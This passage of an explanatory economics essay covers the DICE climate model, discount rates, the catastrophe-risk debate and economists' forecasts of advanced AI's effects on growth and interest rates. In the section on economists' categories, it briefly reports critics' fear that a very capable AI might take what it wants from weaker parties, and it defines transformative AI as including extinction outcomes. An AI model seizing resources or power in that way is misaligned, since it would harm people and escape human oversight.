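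The period used for the comparison also matters. Poledna and colleagues cite work by Marco Del Negro and co-authors, who found in 2016 that adding a financial sector to a DSGE model improved its forecasts in periods of financial distress but not in calm ones. Someone who chose between the two versions based on their forecasts in a calm decade could easily have picked the one that forecasts worse in a crisis.

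## Climate models that run for a century

Governments deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions must weigh costs today against damage that will mostly come decades later. Economists usually advise them with integrated assessment models, the kind of model that was so wrong about solar power. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which William Nordhaus developed around 1990. The United States and other governments have used it to put a price on emissions.

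### How DICE works

DICE extends the saving problem of the couple aged 45 to the whole world. Every five years a single planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary investment and cutting emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version. The planner maximises

$$W = \sum_t \Pi_t\, L_t\, \frac{c_t^{\,1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

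where $L_t$ is the population, $c_t$ is consumption per head, $\Pi_t$ is the weight on people alive in year $t$, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner has perfect foresight, which *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* calls a clear simplification. It knows what every future level of warming will cost and how the price of cutting emissions will change.

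Producing goods causes emissions, emissions build up in the atmosphere, and the planet warms with a delay. Warming of $T$ degrees Celsius since 1765 destroys a share of output equal to $0.003467\,T^2$, or 3.1 per cent at 3 degrees. Cutting emissions to zero would have cost 11 per cent of output in 2020, and in the model that cost falls to 2.7 per cent by 2100. The planner cuts emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne would cause.

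Under current policies, the model projects 3.6 degrees of warming by 2100. The planner's best policy limits this to 2.6 degrees and is worth about $120 trillion today, or 1.8 per cent of the value of all future consumption. The model's most widely used output is the social cost of carbon. To calculate it, an economist adds one tonne of carbon dioxide to the model in 2020, follows the extra warming, and sums the lost consumption in every later year, giving distant years less weight. Under current policies, the social cost of carbon is $66 per tonne.

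### The Ramsey rule

How much less weight distant years get depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future dollar loses value to the planner. Suppose the planner takes a dollar of consumption from each person today and invests it at an interest rate $r$, so that each has $1+r$ dollars more next year. Those dollars count for less, partly because the planner may be impatient and give next year's well-being a weight of only $1/(1+\delta)$. If consumption grows at a rate $g$, people will also be richer next year and gain less from an extra dollar. When $\eta$ is 1, someone twice as rich gains half as much from it, and when $\eta$ is 2, a quarter as much. Under the best plan, moving a dollar between the two years gains nothing, so

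$$1 = \frac{1+r}{1+\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{(1+g)^{\eta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \delta + \eta g$$

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. The discount rate equals impatience plus the product of aversion to inequality and growth. The couple aged 45 are a special case, with no interest and no impatience, so their spending does not grow.

Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government and called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus recommended starting slowly. Much of their disagreement came from the numbers they put into this rule:

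| | Impatience | Aversion to inequality | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

With Stern's numbers, it is worth spending more than fifty times as much to prevent the same loss.

Suppose each rate has an even chance of being right. The loss is then worth $127 billion on average, the same as at a single rate of about 2.1 per cent. That rate is far below 3.45 per cent, the average of the two, because nearly all of the $127 billion comes from the lower rate. The higher rate shrinks the loss to almost nothing after a century. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved that the single rate keeps falling as the horizon lengthens, towards the lowest rate that has any chance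 of being right. In this example it is 3.2 per cent for a loss ten years away and 1.6 per cent for one three hundred years away.

The answer is very different if we ask how much to invest today to have $1 trillion on average in a hundred years. If the return is equally likely to be 1.4 or 5.5 per cent, $9 billion is enough, because nearly all of the average comes from the high return. But this calculation treats a dollar as equally useful in a rich future and a poor one. High returns usually come with fast growth, which makes people richer and less in need of the money, and this is a good reason to prefer Weitzman's answer.

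The latest DICE model uses a discount rate that starts at 4.5 per cent and declines, partly because long-run growth is uncertain. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that this could make the planner inconsistent over time, meaning it would later want to change its original plan. They interpret such a change as a result of learning.

### Which assumption matters most?

Barrage and Nordhaus ran the model with different discount rates and with damage three times as high.

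| Assumption | Social cost of carbon in 2020, dollars per tonne |
|---|---|
| Current policies, standard settings | 66 |
| Triple damage | 124 |
| Constant discount rate of 5% | 32 |
| Constant discount rate of 3% | 87 |
| Constant discount rate of 2% | 176 |
| Constant discount rate of 1% | 485 |

The discount rate matters most over the ranges tested. It is also a large part of why, as the Cato Institute recounts, the official US estimate of the social cost of carbon was $7 or less during Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden.

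Growth affects the present value of future damage partly through the discount rate. With Nordhaus's other numbers, each extra percentage point of growth adds two points to the rate. If growth over a whole century could lie anywhere in the range that Müller and Watson gave for fifty years, 0.7 to 2.4 per cent, the $1 trillion loss would be worth $57 billion today at the lowest growth rate and $2.2 billion at the highest. But DICE also assumes that damage rises in proportion to output, so a richer world loses more. With Nordhaus's numbers, losing 1 per cent of output in a century is equivalent to losing 0.034 per cent today if growth is 2 per cent, and 0.087 per cent if growth is 1 per cent. With Stern's numbers, it is equivalent to losing about 0.9 per cent in both cases.

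The planner's rationality has little direct effect on the social cost of carbon. A 2022 study, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, used the GIVE model, which starts from statistical projections of population and growth instead of a planner's choices. At a discount rate of 2 per cent it gave $185 a tonne, close to the $176 from DICE. This suggests that an economist could drop the optimising planner, keep the discount rate, and get much the same answer. The agreement does not show that either figure is right, since the models of NAFTA also agreed with one another.

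### Describing people and advising governments

The assumption of rational agents matters more in choosing the discount rate. The working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) gives two interpretations of the planner. The planner's choices can describe what competitive markets would do, or they can be a way to judge which policies are best for people. Barrage and Nordhaus set impatience and inequality aversion so that the model matches market returns, and they stress that doing so does not endorse the existing distribution of income, any more than a marine biologist passes moral judgement on what whales eat.

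Evidence about how people behave can count against the first interpretation, and Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, used it against Stern. A family that follows the Ramsey rule and earns a constant return $r$ saves a share $(r-\delta)/(\eta r)$ of its income, if its future earnings are counted as part of its wealth. With Stern's numbers and a return of 6 per cent, that share is 98 per cent. If impatience $\delta$ is 2 per cent and aversion to inequality $\eta$ is 2, values Weitzman thought most economists would accept, the share is a third, which is still a great deal for most families.

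Those more usual numbers don't match market returns. With them, the rule, extended to allow for risk, predicts an average return of 5.9 per cent on safe government debt and 6 per cent on shares. Weitzman put the actual returns at about 1 and 7 per cent. An economist who wants to learn people's preferences from the market therefore has to decide which return to use, and economists have written thousands of articles without settling why the gap between the two is so large.

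DICE now takes a safe return of 2 per cent and adds half of the 5-point premium that investors earn for risk, which gives 4.5 per cent. This assumes that climate investments share about half of the economy's risk. Weitzman also considered a share of one half, arguing that warming mostly affects outdoor activities such as farming, which need not rise and fall with the rest of the economy. But he averaged the present values that the safe and risky returns imply, instead of the returns themselves, and got a rate of 1.7 per cent for a loss a century away. At that rate the $1 trillion loss is worth $184 billion today, compared with $12 billion at a constant 4.5 per cent, though the rate in DICE declines over time. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that the evidence for the one-half share is thin.

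Market returns also depend on whose saving sets them. *Discounting Nordhaus* uses an older theory of growth to argue that a planner whose preferences match those returns has the preferences of the owners of capital. The saving of most Danish workers who did not respond to changes in their pensions also reveals little about how they weigh the future.

This evidence does not show how much weight a government should give people who will be alive in 2125. If people save too little for their own old age, that does not mean their great-grandchildren matter less. Stern assumed almost no impatience because he thought all generations should count equally. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, replied that economists have no special authority on this ethical question and that policymakers choose the rate of impatience. The rate could even be negative if they believed that later generations deserve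 more.

When the planner is used to advise governments, rationality mainly requires them to be consistent, which is demanding whether they follow Stern or Nordhaus. A government that accepts Stern's numbers should also want far more investment of every other kind. If it accepts Nordhaus's aversion to inequality, it should believe that a dollar does a hundred times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income, and so spend much more on foreign aid.

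Market returns can still matter to a government that cares about its descendants as much as about its citizens. If other investments return 5.5 per cent a year, $4.7 billion invested today will grow to $1 trillion in a century, so our descendants would be better off if we invested $249 billion than if we spent it on preventing the loss. But somebody has to keep the money invested for the whole century and then give it to the people who suffer the damage. The return also has to last, and climate change might lower it.

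### Damage that nobody has observed

Pindyck called integrated assessment models "close to useless" for policy, partly because their modellers "make up" the link between warming and lost output. In his account, Nordhaus justified the loss figures in an earlier version of DICE by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had taken them from a survey of several integrated assessment models.

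The latest version rests on more evidence but still depends on a good deal of judgement. Of the 3.1 per cent loss at 3 degrees, 1.6 points come from published studies, which mostly leave out effects such as extreme weather and social unrest. Another point comes from a study of tipping points, such as melting permafrost. Barrage and Nordhaus add the last half point for whatever is still missing, which brings the total to almost double the 2016 version's figure. They also attach a "warning label" to the formula for large temperature increases, because they fitted it to warming of 1 to 4 degrees.

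The warning matters because very different formulas can give similar losses for small amounts of warming. A formula in which losses rise with the square of warming and one in which they rise with the fourth power can both give a loss of 3.1 per cent at 3 degrees. At 1.5 degrees, the first gives 0.8 per cent and the second 0.2, a difference that ordinary ups and downs in output would hide. At 6 degrees, the first gives 12.5 per cent and the second 50.

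Pindyck also thinks warming is more likely to slow growth than to remove a fixed share of output. He cites a study of 136 countries over fifty years in which higher temperatures reduced growth rates. If warming lowers growth by only 0.1 points a year, income will be about 10 per cent lower after a century, and the loss will keep growing. But he notes that such studies cover small temperature changes, and that nobody has data on an economy in the fifty years after it warmed by 5 degrees.

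In a prominent statistical study published in *Nature* in April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), estimated that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. *Nature* published two critiques in August 2025, and the three researchers retracted the paper that December. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025) reports that critics faulted the data and methods and considered the estimate too high. The researchers broadly agreed and corrected the data and methods, but the changes were too large for an ordinary correction. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they planned to submit a new version for peer review. In a statement to journalists from PIK (2025), they maintained that the economic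 effects of climate change are large and outweigh the cost of ambitious action.

Retraction Watch had also asked Wenz about spatial correlation, the tendency of neighbouring regions to have similar weather and economic conditions. A heatwave that covers a hundred regions is closer to one observation than to a hundred, so a study that counts it as a hundred will look far more precise than it is.

The retraction is not evidence against rational-agent models, because the estimate did not come from one. DICE did not depend on the estimate either, since Barrage and Nordhaus published their article a month earlier. But the episode shows how quickly an uncertain figure can reach policymakers. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* points out that a network of central banks and financial supervisors had only just updated its climate scenarios based on the retracted paper.

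### Small chances of catastrophe

Weitzman thought Stern might be right to want strong action, but as insurance against a small chance of ruin rather than for the reasons Stern gave. Doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by roughly $1.2/(1-f)$ degrees, where $f$ measures how strongly warming causes further warming. That is 3 degrees if $f$ is 0.6, 6 degrees if it is 0.8, and 10 degrees if it is 0.88, so a modest underestimate of $f$ can make a terrible future look manageable. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he guessed that, with only gradual action, warming had about a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 10 degrees within two centuries or so. He called his figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

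His main result does not depend on those figures. If $\eta$ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth. If each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected value of an extra dollar, and the total is finite. If each is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much, the total is infinite, and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. Weitzman argued that probabilities can fall this slowly, because nobody has enough data on extreme events to rule them out. His uncertainty is close to Knight's, although he still gives every outcome a probability.

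Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, answered that the theorem holds only if probabilities fall very slowly as outcomes become more extreme and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with those preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision, and no society behaves like that. He also found that falls in consumption during past disasters were not distributed as the theorem requires, and concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun". But he agreed that extreme events sometimes matter enormously.

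The point about asteroids is convincing, and Weitzman had to put a limit on the value of avoiding catastrophe to get a finite answer. The point about past disasters is weaker, because none of them happened on a planet 6 degrees warmer. *Testing the dismal theorem* looked for Weitzman's infinite total in three integrated assessment models. Two did not support it, and the third did at low discount rates. But the extreme outcomes in those models depend on their damage formulas, which are least reliable at high temperatures.

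Pindyck would replace the models with a simpler exercise in which economists and climate scientists agree on plausible catastrophes and rough probabilities, as analysts did for nuclear war. In a later paper, he argued that attaching probabilities to the unknown numbers inside a large model "would buy us nothing". His own proposal also needs probabilities that nobody can check, and a discount rate, but everyone can see what they are. He thought the official estimate, then $21 or $33 a tonne, might do as a starting point for a carbon tax.

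Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2022), in *The economics of immense risk, urgent action and radical change*, argue that integrated assessment models rest on "flawed foundations", which matter most when risks are immense and the economy has to change radically. In DICE, the main market failure is that emitters do not pay for the damage they do, and a carbon price corrects it. Stern (2022), in slides for a talk at Princeton, points to many other market failures and to missing markets.

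In DICE, the cost of replacing fossil fuels falls by 1 per cent a year until 2050, or 26 per cent in thirty years, whatever the planner does. But if costs fall as firms build more, as they did with solar panels, early action makes later action cheaper, and a planner who knew this would have a reason to start sooner. Solar panels got cheaper much faster than 1 per cent a year, though DICE's figure covers every use of fossil fuels, including some that solar panels do little to replace.

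Barrage and Nordhaus reply to such complaints that a simple model can show the trade-off between consumption now and later more clearly than a detailed one. They also ran DICE with a precautionary limit of 2 degrees on warming. That policy was worth $107 trillion more than current policies, while the planner's best policy was worth $120 trillion more. In the model, the stricter limit therefore costs about $12 trillion, or 0.2 per cent of the value of all future consumption. This assumes that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, and the cost would be higher if some did not.

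## Economic forecasts of advanced AI

DICE, like most long-range models, takes productivity growth as given. Advanced AI could change that growth, but economists' estimates of what it will add to yearly growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to more than 25 points.

### Tasks and bottlenecks

The lowest well-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks that a technology affects times the average saving on those tasks. AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, firms would find it worth using within ten years for about 23 per cent of those, and it would cut their cost by about 14 per cent:

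$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

AI would therefore raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent in ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

In 2018 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied what happens if AI also automates research. If better technology does more of the research, the growth rate might double whenever technology becomes twice as good. Starting from growth of 2 per cent a year, technology would take 25 years to double, and each later doubling would take half as long as the one before, so output would become infinite after 50 years. Nobody expects that to happen, so something missing from the equations must eventually slow growth. Aghion and his co-authors stressed bottlenecks, the tasks that machines cannot do.

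Bottlenecks matter a great deal even when AI is very good at everything else. Suppose that production needs every task in fixed proportions, tasks AI can do account for a share $s$ of the cost, and AI cuts the cost of those tasks by a fraction $q$. The same resources then produce $1/(1-sq)$ times as much.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Saving on those tasks | Output from the same resources |
|---|---|---|
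| 4.6% | 14.4% | 1.007 times as much |
| 20% | 50% | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 times |
| 95% | 99% | 17 times |
| 100% | 99% | 100 times |

The first row is Acemoglu's case. In the last two rows, the 5 per cent of tasks that still need people reduce the gain from 100-fold to 17-fold.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and that the gains would probably fade unless AI also automated the production of ideas. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were more optimistic, giving roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

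The models behind the lowest and highest forecasts both assume that firms choose the cheapest way to produce. Replacing those firms with slow, habit-bound ones would delay the gains in every model, but it would not turn a forecast of 0.66 per cent into one of explosive growth. The forecasts differ because economists disagree about which tasks AI will do and whether research is one of them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, asks why a model with four routes from AI to productivity produces so small an effect. Part of the reason is that the calculation counts savings on tasks people already do and leaves out new discoveries.

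### Acemoglu's forecast after two years

Acemoglu's inputs already look too low. They came from studies of GPT-4 and computer vision, but AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. If firms found AI worth using for three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain over ten years would be about 4 per cent, which is six times Acemoglu's figure but still only 0.4 points a year.

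The result itself is much harder to check. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). But a new data centre adds to GDP in the year firms build it, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive, and Slok had earlier pointed to limited productivity gains. Large banks expect American growth to slow from 2.6 per cent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 per cent in 2027, mainly because AI investment will grow more slowly, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026).

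An effect as small as the one Acemoglu predicted would not show up in these data. A one-point change in average growth takes about sixteen years to detect, and halving the change quadruples the time needed. A change of 0.07 points would take more than three thousand years to detect. So the data can refute the forecast only if AI's effect turns out to be many times larger, as the effect of computers was in the 1990s boom. Output per hour in that boom rose 14 per cent above its earlier trend in about eight years (Klein 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Rates*).

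### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) is the most recent large survey of economists. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public.

The median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent annual growth for the American economy. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run, so the respondents expected AI to raise growth modestly.

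Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or even days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer prize. The average economist gave a 61 per cent chance that either the rapid scenario or a "moderate" one between these two would happen.

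Even under the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of all wealth. These would be large changes, but all have precedents in American history. Income multiplies by 2.4 over 25 years at 3.5 per cent annual growth, compared with about 700 at 30 per cent, a common definition of explosive growth.

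The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. These reasons are sensible, but they rest on evidence from an economy in which machines have never been able to do most of the work. Economists who rely on them are like Hausman's used-car buyer, who uses a road test to judge how a car will perform in conditions the test didn't cover.

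EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether American GDP per head will rise by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20 per cent.

### Do economists' categories mislead them?

Some people who work on AI safety think that training in economics makes it harder to think about advanced AI, by which they mean AI that can found and run companies, do research and quickly learn to operate any robot. They make four main criticisms.

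Economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital, and they count AI as capital, like machinery and vehicles. But an AI that could start a company and hire others would behave more like a worker, or like an immigrant population that could copy itself.

Economists also expect markets to settle at an equilibrium. More workers create more demand for work, which keeps wages from collapsing, while goods get cheaper as firms make more of them. An AI worker would be both a worker and a good. As AI got cheaper, people would use more of it, which would lower its price further.

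The third complaint is that GDP can miss a transformation. If the price of a service falls by 99 per cent and people use ten times as much of it, they spend a tenth as much on it as they used to. The service then counts for less in GDP, however much it has changed their lives.

The most serious criticism is that economics courses focus on mutually beneficial trade. A species or country that is much stronger than another sometimes does better by taking what it wants, and critics fear the same could be true of a very capable AI.

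These are objections to the categories economists sort things into, not to the assumption of rational agents. An economist could change the categories and still model agents as optimising. The fourth point even assumes a rational agent, an AI that works out what serves its goals. The second point is also weaker than it looks, because a market can balance supply and demand at every moment while both grow explosively, and the models with a singularity are equilibrium models.

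Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mostly because they had different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views about how fast AI will improve. This is evidence against the common reply that economists understand the critics' arguments and simply doubt that AI will become so capable. Economists who accepted the rapid scenario for the sake of argument still forecast growth of 3.5 per cent, which supports the critics but does not prove them right, because a few persistent bottlenecks would also keep growth low.

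Economic training can also expose a bad argument about AI. In February 2026 an essay describing an imagined crisis in 2028 went viral, and some people blamed it for a fall in share prices. It predicted that AI would replace office workers, that spending would collapse, and that output would keep rising with nobody to buy it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, the economist Basil Halperin objects that someone has to receive the income from that output. Anyone who builds an economic model has to specify who receives that income and what they spend it on.

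### Reading forecasts from interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so their beliefs may be better informed than survey answers. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes inferring their beliefs about transformative AI from real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. It defines transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30 per cent a year or causes human extinction. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, or if they expect to die. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract lenders, so the prospect of either outcome should raise long-term rates today. This again applies the Ramsey rule, with the risk of extinction acting as extra impatience.

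Halperin applied the argument in March 2026, when the real interest rate on 30-year American government debt was 2.75 per cent. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what investors would demand if they expected 30 per cent growth. He concluded that investors do not have much confidence that such growth will come soon.

How much confidence the rate rules out is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that income grows by 2 per cent a year for ten years and then either keeps growing at that rate or takes off at 30 per cent a year for the next twenty. After a take-off, people would be about 230 times as rich as today, and an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. If investors are not impatient and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, the 30-year rate depends on the chance they give to a take-off:

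| Chance of a take-off | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.75% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 19.9% |

A 20 per cent chance of a take-off raises the rate by only 0.75 percentage points, because people buy bonds mainly for the futures in which they will need the money. The resulting rate of 2.75 per cent matches that of March 2026 only by coincidence, since the 2 per cent in the first row is an assumption. If the rate would otherwise have been 1 per cent, 2.75 per cent would imply a chance of about 40 per cent. Real rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not sure of a take-off within a decade or so, but they are compatible with investors taking the possibility seriously. They are even less informative about milder booms, and Halperin thinks an expectation of 5 per cent growth would be hard to detect in them.

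The argument also depends on investors being well informed and far-sighted. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledged that low interest rates could mean either that transformative AI is far off or that markets are badly wrong. An investor who expects transformative AI and bets on higher rates may lose money for years before being proved right, and one who expects extinction would not be alive to collect if right. Forecasters overestimated interest rates for decades, which suggests that people can be slow to learn even about a familiar variable, and nobody has experienced 30 per cent growth.

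People must then act on their beliefs by saving less. Most Danish workers did not adjust their saving even when their own pensions changed. Chow and colleagues reply that the link between growth and interest rates still holds in models where some households follow rules of thumb or look only a short way ahead. This seems right as long as enough wealthy investors respond.

A harder problem is that AI may not make everyone richer, and being richer may not mean what it usually means. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. A dollar in 2050 may be worth much more if it buys twenty more healthy years than if it buys a fifth car. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save more. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca argues that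 people would compete to own assets before AI replaces their labour, pushing interest rates up. According to Blockworks, a second paper by Maresca finds that AI that automates most labour can lower rates even while growth speeds up.

### What the data say about growth and rates

Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The British data, the longest of the four, begin in 1985 and contain fewer than two separate twenty-year periods. Using forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues also found that rates rise when people expect more growth. Earlier studies, including one by Lunsford and West, had found a weak or negative link between rates and growth, though mostly with shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation. All of this evidence comes from growth of a few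 per cent a year, and the argument extends it to growth of 30 per cent a year.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas they should rise if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

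In the standard model, an average release would have lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The first figure would mean that 30 releases took 1.5 points off expected growth, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of them, or AI may make government debt safer by raising tax revenue. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations, but the result makes it hard to read AI forecasts directly from interest rates, because it puts the sign of the effect in doubt.

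Real rates have risen further during 2026. The US ten-year real rate was 2.91 per cent on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, but thought inflation and government deficits mattered more. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blames the deficits. Long-term rates hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, although they should have fallen if AI had been holding them up. Nearly 60 per cent of economists in a February 2026 poll, which Robeco's *Divergent* describes, expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows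 down the economy.

AI companies, meanwhile, are spending as if they expected a boom. Andrews and Farboodi cite *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, in which Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from this spending that expected growth is high but very uncertain. So the companies and the bond market seem to disagree. They could not disagree in a model with rational expectations, where everyone holds the same correct probabilities. An economist who uses such a model to interpret the companies' spending or the bond market has to decide whose beliefs to treat as rational.

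### AI systems as rational agents

In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman wrote that AI researchers were in effect trying to build the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, which they called *machina economicus*. If AI agents come to manage people's savings, set prices and trade, rational-agent models might describe the economy better than they do today.

The trading experiments of 2025 and 2026 give this idea mixed support. Two of the best models in Saxena and colleagues' tests followed the trend when they traded with a weaker model, and earned more than it did. Their behavior was arguably rational, but rational expectations are a property of a whole market, and these markets still had bubbles.

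AI agents seem likely to make it more realistic to assume that people optimise. An agent that served its owner's interests could adjust the owner's saving whenever the rules changed, which most Danish workers did not do. But if most people relied on copies of the same AI model, their mistakes might cancel out less.

Better reasoning would also not supply missing data, and a lack of data is what limited the Bayesian forecasters in Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson. Switching to AI agents would itself be a structural break. Suppose that 15 per cent of people respond to a new pension subsidy by moving 1,000 each, so the average response is 150. If AI agents later respond in the same way on behalf of 90 per cent of people, the average is 900, and a model estimated on the old data underestimates the response by a factor of six.
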